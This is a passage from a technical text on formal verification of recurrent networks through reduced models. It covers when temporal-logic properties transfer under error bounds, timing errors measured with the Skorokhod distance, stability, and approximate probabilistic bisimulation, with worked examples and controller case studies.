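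Suppose the reduced model repeats the outputs 1, 0.2, −0.5 forever and the predicate is y − 0.9 ≥ 0. "Eventually" and "infinitely often" have margin 0.1, and "eventually always" has margin −1.4. If the network's output stays within ε = 0.05 of the reduced model's, it is at least 0.95 at every third step, so it reaches 0.9 infinitely often but never stays at or above it.

A plain "eventually" requires the error bound to hold only at one step where h(ŷ) exceeds Lε. If the supremum of h(ŷ(t)) exceeds Lε, such a step T exists, and the network satisfies the predicate at T.

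"Infinitely often" and "eventually always" depend only on the long run, because changing finitely many outputs does not change the margin of either property. Transfer therefore depends on the limit superior of the output difference, which can be far smaller than ε. In an earlier example, one output decays from 100 to zero and the other is always zero. The precision ε is 100, but the difference tends to zero, so "eventually always |y| ≤ 0.5" transfers from the zero model even though its margin there is only 0.5.

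### Error bounds that stop at a horizon

Suppose the reduced model's output stays at 0, while the network's output starts at 0 and increases by 0.0001 at each step. The outputs differ by 0.05 after 500 steps, so a comparison over that period gives ε = 0.05. The reduced model satisfies "eventually always |y| ≤ 0.5" with a margin of 0.5, ten times this ε. But the network's output stays above 0.5 after step 5,000, so the network violates the property.

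Refutations fail to transfer for the same reason. The reduced model violates "eventually y ≥ 1" by a margin of 1, yet the network satisfies it. The drift also makes the network violate the safety property "always |y| ≤ 0.5", so transferring an unbounded "always" also requires an error bound that holds for all time. Without contraction, even a tiny one-step error can accumulate like this.

Trained networks often drift, and a search for fixed points may return slow points, where the state moves very little but does not stop. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) explains that slow points should be expected because a fixed point holds the same state forever, but training covers only a finite time. In one of its navigation networks, the accuracy of reading position from the state began to fall after about 25 extra simulation steps.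 *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) also counts slow points as fixed points.

Sussillo and Barak measure slowness by q, half the squared speed of the state. They trained a network of 100 units to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to store two numbers. They found two true fixed points and a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. A normal trial lasted about 30 seconds, during which the drift along the sheet was negligible. To make the drift visible, they ran the network for 1,000 seconds from points with q at most 10⁻⁷. This threshold allows speeds up to about 0.00045 per second. At that speed, the state would move 0.013 in 30 seconds and 0.45 in 1,000 seconds. The drift example would fall well below the threshold, since at one step per second its q is 5 × 10⁻⁹.

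A slow point may have no fixed point anywhere near it. Sussillo and Barak give the example

ẋ₁ = x₂ − (x₁² + 1/4 + a),  ẋ₂ = x₁ − x₂

For small a > 0, the speed has a local minimum near (0.5, 0.5), but the system has no fixed point. Adding the two equations shows that x₁ + x₂ falls at a rate of (x₁ − 0.5)² + a, so every run eventually leaves any bounded region. With a = 0.0001, q is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ at the minimum, and a run that enters the slow region from above takes about 630 time units to pass through. A reduced model with a stable fixed point there could match the system for hundreds of time units and still satisfy "eventually always near (0.5, 0.5)", which the system violates.

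Contraction around a slow point can guarantee that a true fixed point is nearby. Suppose one step under a constant input moves the point x* by a distance c, and the update contracts by λ < 1 throughout the ball of radius r = c/(1 − λ) around x*. Any state in the ball then stays in it, because after one step it is at most λr + c = r from x*. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, the ball contains exactly one fixed point, and all runs that start in the ball converge to it. For c = 0.0001 and λ = 0.9, the radius is 0.001. With the same c and λ = 0.9999, it is 1, which is too large to be useful for most tanh networks. The contraction has to hold across the whole ball, so it is not enough for the eigenvalues at x* to have magnitude below 1.

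This also lets one prove "eventually always" with a finite-horizon error bound. One uses the reduced model to show that the network enters such a ball by some step T. Contraction then keeps it there while the input stays constant.

For networks that store an angle, some properties transfer for all time and others do not. The ideal reduced model is a ring of fixed points, one for each angle. *Back to the Continuous Attractor* (Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) studies how small changes to the dynamics affect such a ring. Almost any change destroys the continuum of fixed points. In a six-neuron model, random changes to the weights left between 2 and 12 fixed points. But if the state returns to the ring much faster than it moves along the ring, a theorem guarantees that a nearby attracting ring survives a small enough change.

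The property "the state stays near the ring" can therefore transfer for all time, even while the stored angle drifts. After t steps, the angle has drifted by at most t times the highest speed along the ring. At 0.001 radians per step, the drift can reach about 15 degrees over 256 steps, the length of the training trials in one of the paper's tasks. In the long run, the error depends on the flow around the ring. Most of the trained networks had stable fixed points alternating with saddles. With six equally spaced stable points and saddles halfway between them, the angle can never drift by more than 30 degrees. If the state instead keeps circulating, the error eventually reaches 180 degrees. Ságodi and colleagues found that networks with the same performance over the training period can differ greatly in their long-run errors.

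### Targets smaller than the error

Suppose the output must eventually come within r of a value c. The predicate is r − |y − c| ≥ 0, so the margin is at most r, even if the reduced model reaches c exactly. If r is at most ε, no run of the reduced model can pass the margin test. For example, with c = 0.5, r = 0.03 and ε = 0.05, the reduced model may settle at 0.5 while the network settles at 0.55 and never enters the target range.

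For a target of another shape, the signed distance that Fainekos and Pappas use is at most the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the target. The margin for a strip 0.06 wide is therefore at most 0.03, however long the strip is.

The cap also applies to safety properties that require the output to stay in a small region, such as "always within 0.03 of the reference". Avoiding a small region is easier to prove. With ε = 0.05, if the reduced model always stays at least 0.2 away from a forbidden point, the network always stays at least 0.15 away.

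When the margin cannot prove that the network's output reaches the target, one can sometimes prove it by showing that the output crosses from one side of the target to the other. Suppose the target has radius 0.03 around 0.5, ε = 0.05, and the reduced model's output goes from 0.4 to 0.6. The network's output must then go from at most 0.45 to at least 0.55. If one can also prove that the network's output never changes by more than 0.04 in one step, it must come within 0.02 of 0.5 on the way, which is inside the target. In continuous time, a continuous output must pass through 0.5 itself.

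### Convergence to a point

An output converges to c if, for every δ > 0, it is eventually always within δ of c. When the reduced model's output converges to c, it meets the requirement for each δ with margin δ. These margins have infimum 0, so convergence as a whole has no margin, and only the requirements with δ greater than the error bound ε transfer to the full model.

The network's output therefore eventually stays within any distance greater than ε of c, but it may never come within ε. For example, if the reduced model outputs 0.8ᵗ and the network outputs 0.8ᵗ + 0.05, the network's output is always more than 0.05 from c = 0. The network's output may also fail to converge. For example, 0.8ᵗ + 0.05(−1)ᵗ is within the same error bound and oscillates forever.

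Convergence can instead come from the network's own dynamics. A contracting network under a constant input converges to a fixed point, and the reduced model gives its approximate location. Network A from the threshold example, x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + 0.01, converges to 0.05, while its reduced model converges to 0.

Exact convergence transfers if the output error shrinks to zero. This can happen with a linearization around a true fixed point, because its one-step error vanishes as the state approaches the point. If the network is contracting there, the accumulated error also vanishes. This argument does not apply to a linearization around a slow point.

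### Loops and dead ends in finite models

A finite automaton built from cells has a transition from one cell to another whenever some state in the first moves into the second. This can create endless loops that no real run follows. Take the decaying system x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) on the interval from 0 to 1, with four cells of width 0.25. The cell from 0.5 to 0.75 contains 0.7, which moves to 0.56 in the same cell, so the automaton has a transition from this cell to itself and can stay there forever. The automaton therefore violates "eventually y < 0.5", although every run of the system satisfies it.

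Like any extra run, this loop cannot produce a false proof. It also does not prevent a proof of "always at most 1.2", since repeating a cell adds no new outputs. But it prevents proofs of deadlines, even though deadlines are safety properties, because the automaton can stay in the loop until the deadline has passed.

Smaller cells can remove the loop. With eight cells of width 0.125, every transition from a cell above 0.5 leads to a lower cell, so the automaton gets below 0.5 in at most four steps, which is also the true worst case. But the cell that touches 0 keeps its loop at every width, so no single refinement into equal cells proves "eventually y < δ" for every δ.

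Another remedy is to add a measure of progress. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) describes a method by Kesten, Pnueli and Vardi for building finite abstractions of infinite systems. The basic method is incomplete because of liveness properties, so they add a monitor that tracks a quantity which decreases with progress towards the goal but cannot decrease forever. In the decay example, this could be the number of steps left until the output is below 0.5. The loop would make this number fall endlessly, so the checker can discard the loop.

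Many verification methods do the same with a fairness or progress assumption. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (2018) explains that these assumptions exclude paths of a model that do not represent actual runs. For a trained network, one must first prove that the assumption holds. For example, the assumption that every run eventually leaves each cell is true of the decaying output while it is above 0.5, but false of the three-bit memory, which keeps a stored value until the next pulse.

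A loop found by a checker may also be an artefact of the abstraction. If a finite system violates a liveness property, some violating run is a lasso, a path that leads into a loop. *Temporal Prophecy for Proving Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems* (2021) uses this idea to turn a liveness question into a safety question by fixing a finite abstraction partway through the run and checking whether an abstract state can repeat. If no suitable repetition is possible, the liveness property holds. The property can also hold when such a repetition is possible, because an infinite system can return to the same abstract state without repeating a real one, as the decaying output does within a cell.

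Dead ends, which are states with no next state, cause different errors. A trained network has a next state for every state and input. If a reduced-model state related to a network state has no next state, the reduced model does not simulate the network, and neither safety nor liveness proofs are reliable. For example, suppose the reduced model emits 0 and 1 and then stops, while the network emits 0 and 1 and then 2 forever. The reduced model never violates "always at most 1", but the network does. A checker that considers only infinite runs would also accept "every run eventually reaches 5", because the reduced model has no infinite runs.

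A dead end that only extra runs can reach does not invalidate a proof, but it can cause a false alarm if the checker treats a stopped run as complete, since the run may stop before reaching the target. It does not affect an "always" condition on the outputs, because stopping adds no outputs.

Real runs can also end, for instance when a text classifier reaches the last word. The abstractions in *Regular Abstractions for Array Systems* (2024) preserve infinite counterexamples but may miss finite ones. The paper therefore separately checks, as a safety property, that no run can stop while still violating the liveness property.

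### Stability

An equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if for every distance r > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every run that starts within δ of it stays within r of it forever. It is asymptotically stable if all runs that start close enough also converge to it. These definitions compare runs from neighbouring states, so the transfer theorem does not cover them. Viswanathan, Prabhakar and colleagues point out in *Reasoning about Stability* (2014) that neither LTL nor the standard branching-time logics can express stability.

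Even exact bisimulation need not preserve the stability of an equilibrium. In one example, the states are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the state moves to its square root in each unit of time. Both 0 and 1 are equilibria. A run from 0.0001 passes through 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32 on its way to 1, so 1 is stable and 0 is not. The example assigns no outputs to the states, so the relation that contains every pair of states is a bisimulation. This relation includes the pair of the stable and unstable equilibria.

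Making the whole state visible excludes that relation, but an approximate bisimulation can still hide instability smaller than ε. For example, suppose the single-unit tanh network x(t+1) = tanh(1.001x(t)) is approximated by the reduced model z(t+1) = 0.5z(t). Both output their state and start from the same value between −0.05 and 0.05. The network's state moves towards 0.055 or −0.055 unless it starts at exactly 0, while the reduced model's state decays to 0. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.055, yet the equilibrium at 0 is unstable in the network and asymptotically stable in the reduced model. A short test would not reveal the instability, because a run from 0.000001 takes more than 10,000 steps to get near 0.055.

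Continuity of the relation repairs the problem. Suppose the reduced model exactly simulates the network through a relation R that relates the two equilibria to each other and to nothing else. Suppose also that R is continuous there in both directions, so that states close to one equilibrium are related only to states close to the other. If the reduced model's equilibrium is stable, the network's is too:

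1. To keep the network within r of its equilibrium, continuity gives a distance r′ such that any network state related to a reduced state within r′ is itself within r.
2. Stability of the reduced model gives a δ′ such that its runs from within δ′ stay within r′.
3. Continuity in the other direction gives a δ such that every network state within δ is related only to reduced states within δ′.

A network run that starts within δ therefore has a matching run that stays within r′, so the network stays within r. (The theorem on the slides of Viswanathan and colleagues requires only that R contain the pair of equilibria and be uniformly continuous. The relation of all pairs meets both conditions, so the restriction on what the equilibria may be related to is necessary.)

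Preserving the stability of a moving reference run requires uniform continuity, in which the same δ works at every state. *Pre-orders for Reasoning about Stability* (2012) introduces this requirement after proving that the continuity conditions proposed earlier for equilibria are not enough. If δ could vary between states, the permitted deviation could shrink towards zero as the reference run moves. *Stability Preserving Simulations and Bisimulations for Hybrid Systems* (2015) shows that many classical stability proofs relate a system to a simpler one in this uniformly continuous way. A Lyapunov function, for example, maps a system to a one-dimensional one that is obviously stable. Viswanathan and colleagues also describe the Hartman–Grobman theorem as giving a uniformly continuous bisimulation between a system and its linearization. A linearization can therefore settle the stability of a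 hyperbolic fixed point even without a bound ε on the distance between the two systems.

Proving stability from a finite model requires extra information. Prabhakar and García Soto (2015), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Stability Verification of Hybrid Systems*, give each transition a weight that bounds how much the distance from the equilibrium can grow along it. In one example, runs circle the origin and cross four half-axes, with weights of 0.52, 0.34, 0.52 and 0.34. The product is about 0.03, so each lap brings the state at least 30 times closer to the origin. Without weights, the automaton has the same loop whether runs spiral inward or outward. A system whose runs keep switching between regions is asymptotically stable if all weights are finite and their product on every simple loop is below 1.

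*Simulations and bisimulations for analysis of stability with respect to inputs* (2018) proves that bisimulation does not preserve stability under changing inputs either. The incremental stability used to derive ε therefore has to be established for the network itself.

### Adding a deadline

The usual way to handle an unbounded time horizon is to replace "eventually" with "eventually within T steps", so that an error bound up to step T is enough.

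For a plain "eventually", such a deadline often exists already. Suppose the reduced model and the predicate are continuous, the model's initial states and possible inputs each form a compact set, and every input sequence is allowed. If every run has a margin above Lε, the predicate's value exceeds Lε at some step of each run, and at the same step of all runs with sufficiently similar starting states and inputs up to that step. By compactness, finitely many such groups cover all runs, and the latest of their steps is a common deadline. This deadline may still be too late for the available error bound.

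Other requirements have no common deadline. If a pulse must arrive eventually but may arrive arbitrarily late, no fixed T limits when the memory changes. One can measure the deadline from the pulse instead, as in

always (positive pulse → eventually[0,20] (y₁ − 0.9 ≥ 0))

This rules out an endless wait after the pulse, but the leading "always" still requires either an error bound that holds for all time or its own time limit.

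A deadline of T steps makes "eventually" stricter, because a network that reaches the target at step T + 1 no longer satisfies it. A time limit on "always" makes it weaker. The drifting network satisfies eventually[0,100] always[0,400] |y| ≤ 0.5, which a 500-step error bound is enough to prove, but the formula does not restrict the output after step 500. Deadlines also make the verdict depend on exactly when events happen, and ε does not bound timing errors.

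## Errors in timing, deadlines and the order of events

Suppose two outputs jump from 0 to 1, one at time 5 and the other at time 5.01. Between these times they differ by 1, so the error bound must be at least 1, however short the delay. Both outputs satisfy "at least 0.5 by time 6" with a margin of 0.5, but the margin test requires a margin greater than 1, so it returns "undetermined".

If the output never changes faster than v per unit of time, a delay of τ adds at most vτ to the pointwise error. This is negligible for a slowly drifting output, but the three-bit memory can cross from −1 to 1 within a few steps, and a one-step delay during the crossing can produce an error larger than most margins.

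*Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) gives two common sources of delays between traces: numerical solvers that use different step sizes, and components whose reaction time varies. These delays change during the run, so shifting one trace by a constant amount of time does not realign it with the other.

### Two ways to allow for timing errors

A retiming is a continuous, strictly increasing function r that maps the time interval of one trace onto that of the other. It stretches some parts of the timeline and compresses others without cutting it. The Skorokhod distance between traces ŷ and y is

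inf_r max { sup_t |r(t) − t|,  sup_t d(ŷ(t), y(r(t))) }

The first term is the largest timing error, and the second is the largest output error that remains after retiming. For the two jumps, a retiming that maps time 5 to 5.01 makes the outputs agree everywhere, so the distance is 0.01.

Deshmukh and colleagues rescale times and output values before taking the maximum, because it compares the two. If a delay of 0.5 seconds is as bad as an error of 2 degrees, one divides times by 0.5 and temperatures by 2. A distance of 1 then allows a timing error of up to 0.5 seconds and a temperature error of up to 2 degrees at once.

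A network's trace has values only at whole steps, so one also has to fill the gaps, for example by holding each output until the next step. Where a recording starts and stops can also change the distance, because a retiming matches start with start and end with end. If the recording of the two jumps stops at 5.005, when only one output has jumped, the distance is 1.

For class labels, one can set the distance between different labels to infinity. The Skorokhod distance is then finite only if both traces go through the same labels in the same order, and it measures only the difference in their timing.

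*Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2014) proposes a looser measure with separate tolerances for time and output. *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance* (Gazda and Mousavi, 2020) uses a simplified form, in which two traces are (τ, ε)-close if, for every time t of either trace, the other trace has a time t′ with |t − t′| ≤ τ at which the outputs differ by at most ε. The original definition also limits the total time and the number of jumps.

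Traces at a Skorokhod distance below δ are (δ, δ)-close, because one can match each t with r(t). The converse fails because (τ, ε)-closeness matches each time separately and ignores order. For example, consider a system with two outputs that are 0 except during one pulse each. In one trace, y₁ is 1 from time 1 to 1.1 and y₂ is 1 from 1.1 to 1.2. In the other trace, the pulses come in the opposite order. Each pulse has an exact match 0.1 away, so the traces are (0.1, 0)-close. But a retiming can't reverse the order of the pulses, so it can't match both, and the Skorokhod distance is 1. The formula "y₂ stays at 0 until y₁ is 1" is true of the first trace and false of the second.

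Gazda and Mousavi also study a one-directional version, in which only the times of the first trace need a match in the second. This is much weaker than approximate simulation, which matches whole traces step by step. For example, a trace that is always 0 meets the condition against a trace that keeps switching between 0 and 5, as long as the second returns to 0 often enough, but "always at most 1" is true of the first trace and false of the second.

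### The transfer theorem for retimed traces

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies a formula, every trace at a Skorokhod distance below δ satisfies a loosened version of it. As before, one first rewrites the formula so that "not" applies only to predicates, and then loosens each predicate by the largest change that errors of up to δ in its arguments can cause. For example, y₁ + 10y₂ > 3 becomes y₁ + 10y₂ > 3 − 11δ. (The example printed in the paper subtracts 22δ, twice what the definition requires.)

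The theorem also treats time limits as predicates. The logic's "freeze" operator stores the current time in a variable. To express p until[a,b] q, one stores the starting time as s and the time at which q holds as s′, and requires s′ − s to lie between a and b.

Retiming can move s and s′ by up to δ each. The gap between them grows most, by 2δ, if s moves δ earlier and s′ moves δ later, and it shrinks most, also by 2δ, if both move the other way. The interval [a, b] therefore widens to [a − 2δ, b + 2δ]. For example, suppose the reduced model has a trigger at time 5 and a response at time 15. With δ = 0.1, the network's trigger could come at 4.9 and its response at 15.1, so the delay could grow from 10 to 10.2.

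The rest of the formula keeps its structure because r preserves order. Suppose q holds at s′ on the first trace and p holds from s up to s′. On the second trace, the loosened q holds at r(s′). Each time point between r(s) and r(s′) corresponds to one between s and s′, so the loosened p holds there. Retiming does not preserve the number of steps spent at each value, so "next" does not transfer, and the logic does not include it.

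Loosening "always[a,b] p" shortens its window to [a+2δ, b−2δ] and loosens p. The window shrinks because times near its ends may correspond to times outside it on the other trace.

To prove an unchanged requirement for the network, one applies these changes in reverse to the formula for the reduced model. Take the temperature requirement from earlier, "whenever the temperature exceeds 80, it falls below 60 within 10 time units". If the output error is up to 2 degrees and the timing error up to 0.5, the strengthened formula is

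always (T > 78 → eventually[0,9] T < 58)

The deadline drops from 10 to 9 because the trigger may come 0.5 early and the response 0.5 late. The lower end of the window stays at 0 because an event that follows the trigger still follows it after retiming.

Some formulas don't need their time bounds relaxed by the full 2δ. A retiming matches the two starting times exactly, so a deadline measured from the start of the run needs to be relaxed by only δ. An "eventually" with no deadline needs no relaxation, because a delayed event still happens.

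In the decay example, this settles a case that the pointwise theorem cannot. Suppose the network emits its first output twice and then follows the reduced model exactly, one step late. The largest pointwise difference is 0.2, at step 1. The reduced model satisfies "at most 0.5 by step 5" with a margin of 0.172, so the margin test with ε = 0.2 is inconclusive. But the reduced model reaches 0.5 or less by step 4, so the network does so by step 5 and meets the deadline.

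The freeze operator can also relate several distant events, which MTL cannot always do. One of Deshmukh and colleagues' formulas requires the squares of the three delays between a request, a response and a final confirmation to sum to at most d. The loosened limit is d + 12δ² + 4√3 δ√d, which is about 107 for d = 100 and δ = 0.1.

### Margins in time

Donzé and Maler's margin for shifts in time uses the same minima and maxima as the ordinary margin, but the value of a predicate at each time is how long it has already held, or minus how long it has already failed. In the decay example, "at most 0.5" first holds at step 4 and has held for one step by step 5. The formula "at most 0.5 by step 5" therefore has a margin of one step, so it still holds if the whole trace runs one step late. A second version measures durations forward in time and covers traces that run early.

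As Deshmukh and colleagues point out, these margins cover only a constant shift of the entire signal. They do not cover a run in which the trigger comes early and the response comes late, which is the case that makes the factor 2 necessary.

Another approach is to define the ordinary margin with a distance that tolerates timing errors. *Generalized Robust MTL Semantics for Problems in Cardiac Electrophysiology* (2018) does this for heart signals, to test the algorithms of implanted defibrillators. On recordings from real patients, its distance separated fatal from non-fatal arrhythmias much better than the distances that medical devices use. The paper warns that margins based on the largest pointwise difference can lead to wrong conclusions, with potentially severe consequences for patients.

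### Rules for traces whose events may change order

When traces are only (τ, ε)-close, not every formula can keep its structure. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) derives rules for rewriting an MTL formula satisfied by one system into a looser formula satisfied by the other. Gazda and Mousavi proved that these rules are looser than necessary and proposed tighter ones. In the table, p⁺ is the predicate p loosened by ε.

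| Original formula | Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos | Gazda and Mousavi |
|---|---|---|
| always[a,b] p | always(a+2τ, b−2τ) eventually[0,2τ) p⁺ | always[a+τ, b−τ] p⁺ |
| eventually[a,b] p | eventually(a−2τ, b+2τ) eventually[0,2τ) p⁺ | eventually[a−τ, b+τ] p⁺ |

The tighter rules follow from the definition of closeness. For "always", take any time between a + τ and b − τ on the second trace. Its match on the first trace is at most τ away and so lies between a and b, where p holds. The outputs differ by at most ε, so p⁺ holds on the second trace. For "eventually", the time at which p holds on the first trace has a match at most τ earlier or later. (For windows at least 2τ long, the rule as printed starts the "eventually" window 2τ too late. The table gives the version that the proof supports.)

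Suppose τ = 0.1 and the first trace stays at or below 1.2 from time 5 to time 8. By Gazda and Mousavi's rule, the second stays at or below 1.2 + ε from 5.1 to 7.9. The older rule covers only 5.2 to 7.8, and even then the output may exceed the limit if it comes back within 0.2.

To prove that the older rules are too loose, Gazda and Mousavi construct pairs of traces that are not (τ, ε)-close, even though whenever either trace satisfies a formula, the other satisfies the version rewritten by those rules. For example, with τ = 1, take two traces sampled every 0.9 time units. The first is true at times 0.9 and 1.8, and the second only at 2.7. The nearest match for the first trace's value at 0.9 is 1.8 time units away, which is more than τ, so the traces are not close. But the older rules turn "true at time 0.9" into a condition on the window from −1.1 to 2.9, even before the additional "eventually",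 and this window includes 2.7. The tighter rule gives a window from −0.1 to 1.9, which excludes 2.7.

The older rules are looser partly because they support a stronger theorem. They transfer a formula from any sample of one trace to any matching sample of the other, so the starting time may also shift by τ, whereas the tighter rules keep it fixed.

A deadline that runs from an event needs an extension of 2τ, as under the Skorokhod metric. Gazda and Mousavi state their tighter result, which uses an extension of τ, for all MTL formulas, but it fails for "whenever the trigger occurs, the response follows within ten steps". Suppose the trigger and response occur at steps 5 and 15 in one trace and at steps 4 and 16 in another. The traces are (1, 0)-close and the first satisfies the formula. Applying the tighter rules to each operator extends the deadline to 11 steps, but the response in the second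 trace takes 12. An extension of τ is safe for a single "always" or "eventually" with its window measured from the start of the run.

(τ, ε)-closeness weakens an "until" more. If one trace satisfies "p until q" from time t, Gazda and Mousavi's rule guarantees the loosened p on the other trace only from t + τ, and p may fail up to 2τ before q holds. In the example with two pulses, this allows y₂ to become 1 shortly before y₁ does. A requirement that depends on the order of two events therefore needs either a bound on the Skorokhod distance or a proof that the events are more than 2τ apart, because such events cannot change order when each moves by at most τ.

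### Three case studies

Deshmukh and colleagues built a tool that searches for an input on which two simulated systems have a large Skorokhod distance. It tries an input, computes the distance between the two output traces, and uses the result to choose the next input.

The first case study compares a continuous-time controller for an aircraft's pitch angle with a digital version that has a sensor delay and reads the angle only at fixed intervals. The controller normally settles in about 2.5 seconds. The signals are scaled so that a distance of 1 corresponds to a timing error of 0.5 seconds or an angle error of 0.08 radians. Each row of the table comes from 101 to 106 simulated runs of 5 seconds. The last two columns give the distance in the original units.

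| Sampling time (s) | Largest distance found | Timing error up to (s) | Angle error up to (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.055 | 0.009 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 0.195 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.755 | 0.121 |

The distance grows roughly in proportion to the sampling time at first, but almost quadruples between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds. At 0.5 seconds it exceeds the tolerance of 1.

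We can use these numbers to transfer a settling requirement on a given run. Suppose the continuous controller keeps the angle within 0.02 radians of its target from 2.5 seconds until the end of the run, and the distance on that run is 0.39. The digital controller then keeps the angle within about 0.051 radians of the target from about 2.7 seconds on.

The second case study resembles using a reduced model for a network. The original system is a strongly nonlinear engine model with a controller that keeps the ratio of air to fuel at 14.7. Verification tools cannot handle these dynamics, so engineers had replaced them with polynomial approximations, without a formal guarantee. Deshmukh and colleagues scaled the distance so that 1 corresponds to 0.5 seconds in time or 1.47 in the ratio (10% of the target). After 700 simulations at each engine speed, the largest distances found were 0.31 at 1,000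 revolutions per minute, 0.20 at 1,500 and 0.27 at 2,000. A distance of 0.31 corresponds to differences of at most 0.155 seconds in time and 0.46 in the ratio.

Earlier work reported that both engine models met the same requirements on overshoot and settling time. But the models can meet these requirements with very different margins, so Deshmukh and colleagues argue that comparing verdicts on a few formulas may not be enough to show that two models behave alike.

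In the third case study, the two systems differ only in the numerical method that a four-cylinder engine's speed controller uses to integrate a signal. The limit was a distance of 1, which corresponds to 0.1 seconds or 1% of the output range of 1,000. After 296 simulations and 677 seconds, the search found an input for which this small software change produced a distance of 1.04, above the limit.

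### What testing can establish

The distance between two systems is the supremum of the distances between their traces over all inputs. Each test gives the distance for one input, so the largest value found is a lower bound on the supremum. If that value exceeds the limit, the systems are not close enough, but if it stays below, an untested input may still give a distance above the limit. The 700 simulations at 1,000 revolutions per minute therefore do not prove that the polynomial engine model is always within 0.31 of the original, so one cannot use 0.31 as δ to transfer a proof to all runs.

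Even a refutation depends on how accurately the tool computes the distance between two traces. To save time, the tool considers only retimings that match each segment of one trace with segments of the other inside a limited window. This can make the computed distance too large, but never too small. In a benchmark with two water tanks, widening the window from 20 to 100 segments reduced the average distance from 8.58 to 7.72 and increased the computing time from 0.81 to 3.77 seconds. A computed distance above δ confirms that the true distance exceeds δ only if the window includes every match within a timing error of δ.

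The tool also draws straight lines between samples. If each drawn trace is within Δ of the true one, the computed distance may be wrong by up to 2Δ in either direction. The computed distance for the engine controllers is 1.04, so the true distance is guaranteed to exceed 1 only if Δ is below 0.02.

A proof of closeness must cover all runs. *Formally Verified C Code Generation from Hybrid Communicating Sequential Processes (Full Version)* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses an approximate bisimulation with separate precisions, h for time and ε for values. Transitions can be labelled with durations, and matching durations may differ by less than h. The paper uses this relation to show that C code generated from a model of a physical system and its controller behaves like the model, provided the model meets certain robustness conditions. For the continuous dynamics, a small enough time step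 achieves any value precision larger than the initial error, up to a fixed end time.

The definition limits the timing error of each transition but not the total. If h is 0.01 and every wait in one system is 0.009 longer than the matching wait in the other, the systems are 0.9 time units apart after 100 waits. A deadline that spans many transitions therefore needs a separate bound on the accumulated delay.

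If a network lags behind its reduced model by a constant k steps, one can prove closeness without these measures by delaying the reduced model's output to match. The delayed model stores the last k outputs in its state and emits the oldest. It is itself a reduced model, so one can bound its pointwise error ε in the usual way and apply the ordinary transfer theorem.

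## Random behaviour and bounds that hold with some probability

Probability can enter the comparison in two ways. The network itself may be random, for example because it samples its next output, in which case the probability describes what the network does. Or the network may be deterministic, but the available value of ε is an estimate from sampled runs, so the probability describes how far one can trust the error bound.

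### Markov chains with slightly different probabilities

A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a labelled Markov chain, each state has a label, such as "safe" or "unsafe", which takes the place of the output. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several approximate bisimulations for such chains. The best known is ε-bisimulation, where ε limits differences in probability. We write δ for this limit, to keep ε for differences in output.

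A reflexive and symmetric relation R is an approximate bisimulation of this kind if any two related states s and t have the same label and, for every set A of states,

P(s, A) ≤ P(t, R(A)) + δ

P(s, A) is the probability of moving from s into A in one step, and R(A) is the set of states related to some state in A. Equivalently, one can draw the next states of s and t jointly so that each keeps its own distribution and the two are related with probability at least 1 − δ.

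Under the joint draw, two runs from related states stay related for k steps with probability at least (1 − δ)^k, and their labels agree while they stay related. The probability of any property that depends only on the first k steps therefore differs between the two states by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^k. Spork and colleagues credit this bound to Bian and Abate and give an example where the difference equals the bound.

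For a network that samples its next symbol and receives it as its next input, δ comes from the symbol probabilities. Suppose the network gives three symbols the probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the reduced model gives them 0.69, 0.205 and 0.105. A joint draw can pick the same symbol for both with probability 0.99. If this probability is at least 0.99 at every step where both have received the same symbols so far, joint draws give them the same 50 symbols with probability at least 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

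### A small leak

Suppose one chain stays in a safe state forever. A second chain also starts in a safe state, but at each step it has probability 0.001 of moving to an unsafe state, where it then stays. The two safe states are related with δ = 0.001.

| steps | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probability that the second chain has left | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |

"Safe for 100 steps" has probability 1 in the first chain and about 0.905 in the second, so it transfers with an error of about 9.5 percentage points. "Always safe" has probability 1 in the first chain and 0 in the second, so it does not transfer at all. A smaller leak only delays the difference, as slow drift does in a deterministic network. Keeping the error below 1% for 5,000 steps requires a δ of about 0.000002, and the second chain still eventually leaves with probability 1.

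"Eventually" fails in the same way. Spork and colleagues describe three states that are pairwise related for an arbitrarily small positive δ, although their probabilities of ever reaching a goal are 0, 1/2 and 1.

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*, study the same effect using a distance between states. This distance is the smallest probability, over all ways of drawing the two runs jointly, that their labels ever differ. In the leak example, it is 0 without the leak and 1 for any positive leak. It also jumps from 0 to 1 when two chains toss fair coins forever and one of the coins is made slightly biased. This is because the excess of tails over heads keeps changing sign for a fair coin but grows without limit for a coin biased towards tails.

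The distance does not jump if both chains stop at the first tails, because both runs soon end in the same state. With a bias of δ, the distance is δ/(0.5 + δ), which is at most 2δ. In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) call two states robustly bisimilar if some way of drawing their runs jointly brings them into the same state with probability 1. They prove that bisimilar states stay close under every small enough change of the probabilities exactly when they are robustly bisimilar. They also give a polynomial-time test that covers states at a positive distance. In their opening example, one state is at distance 0.05 from each of two others. After a tiny change in the probabilities, one of these distances is still about 0.05 and the other is 1. Such jumps matter when a reduction merges states whose transition probabilities are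 only estimates.

### Unbounded properties that do transfer

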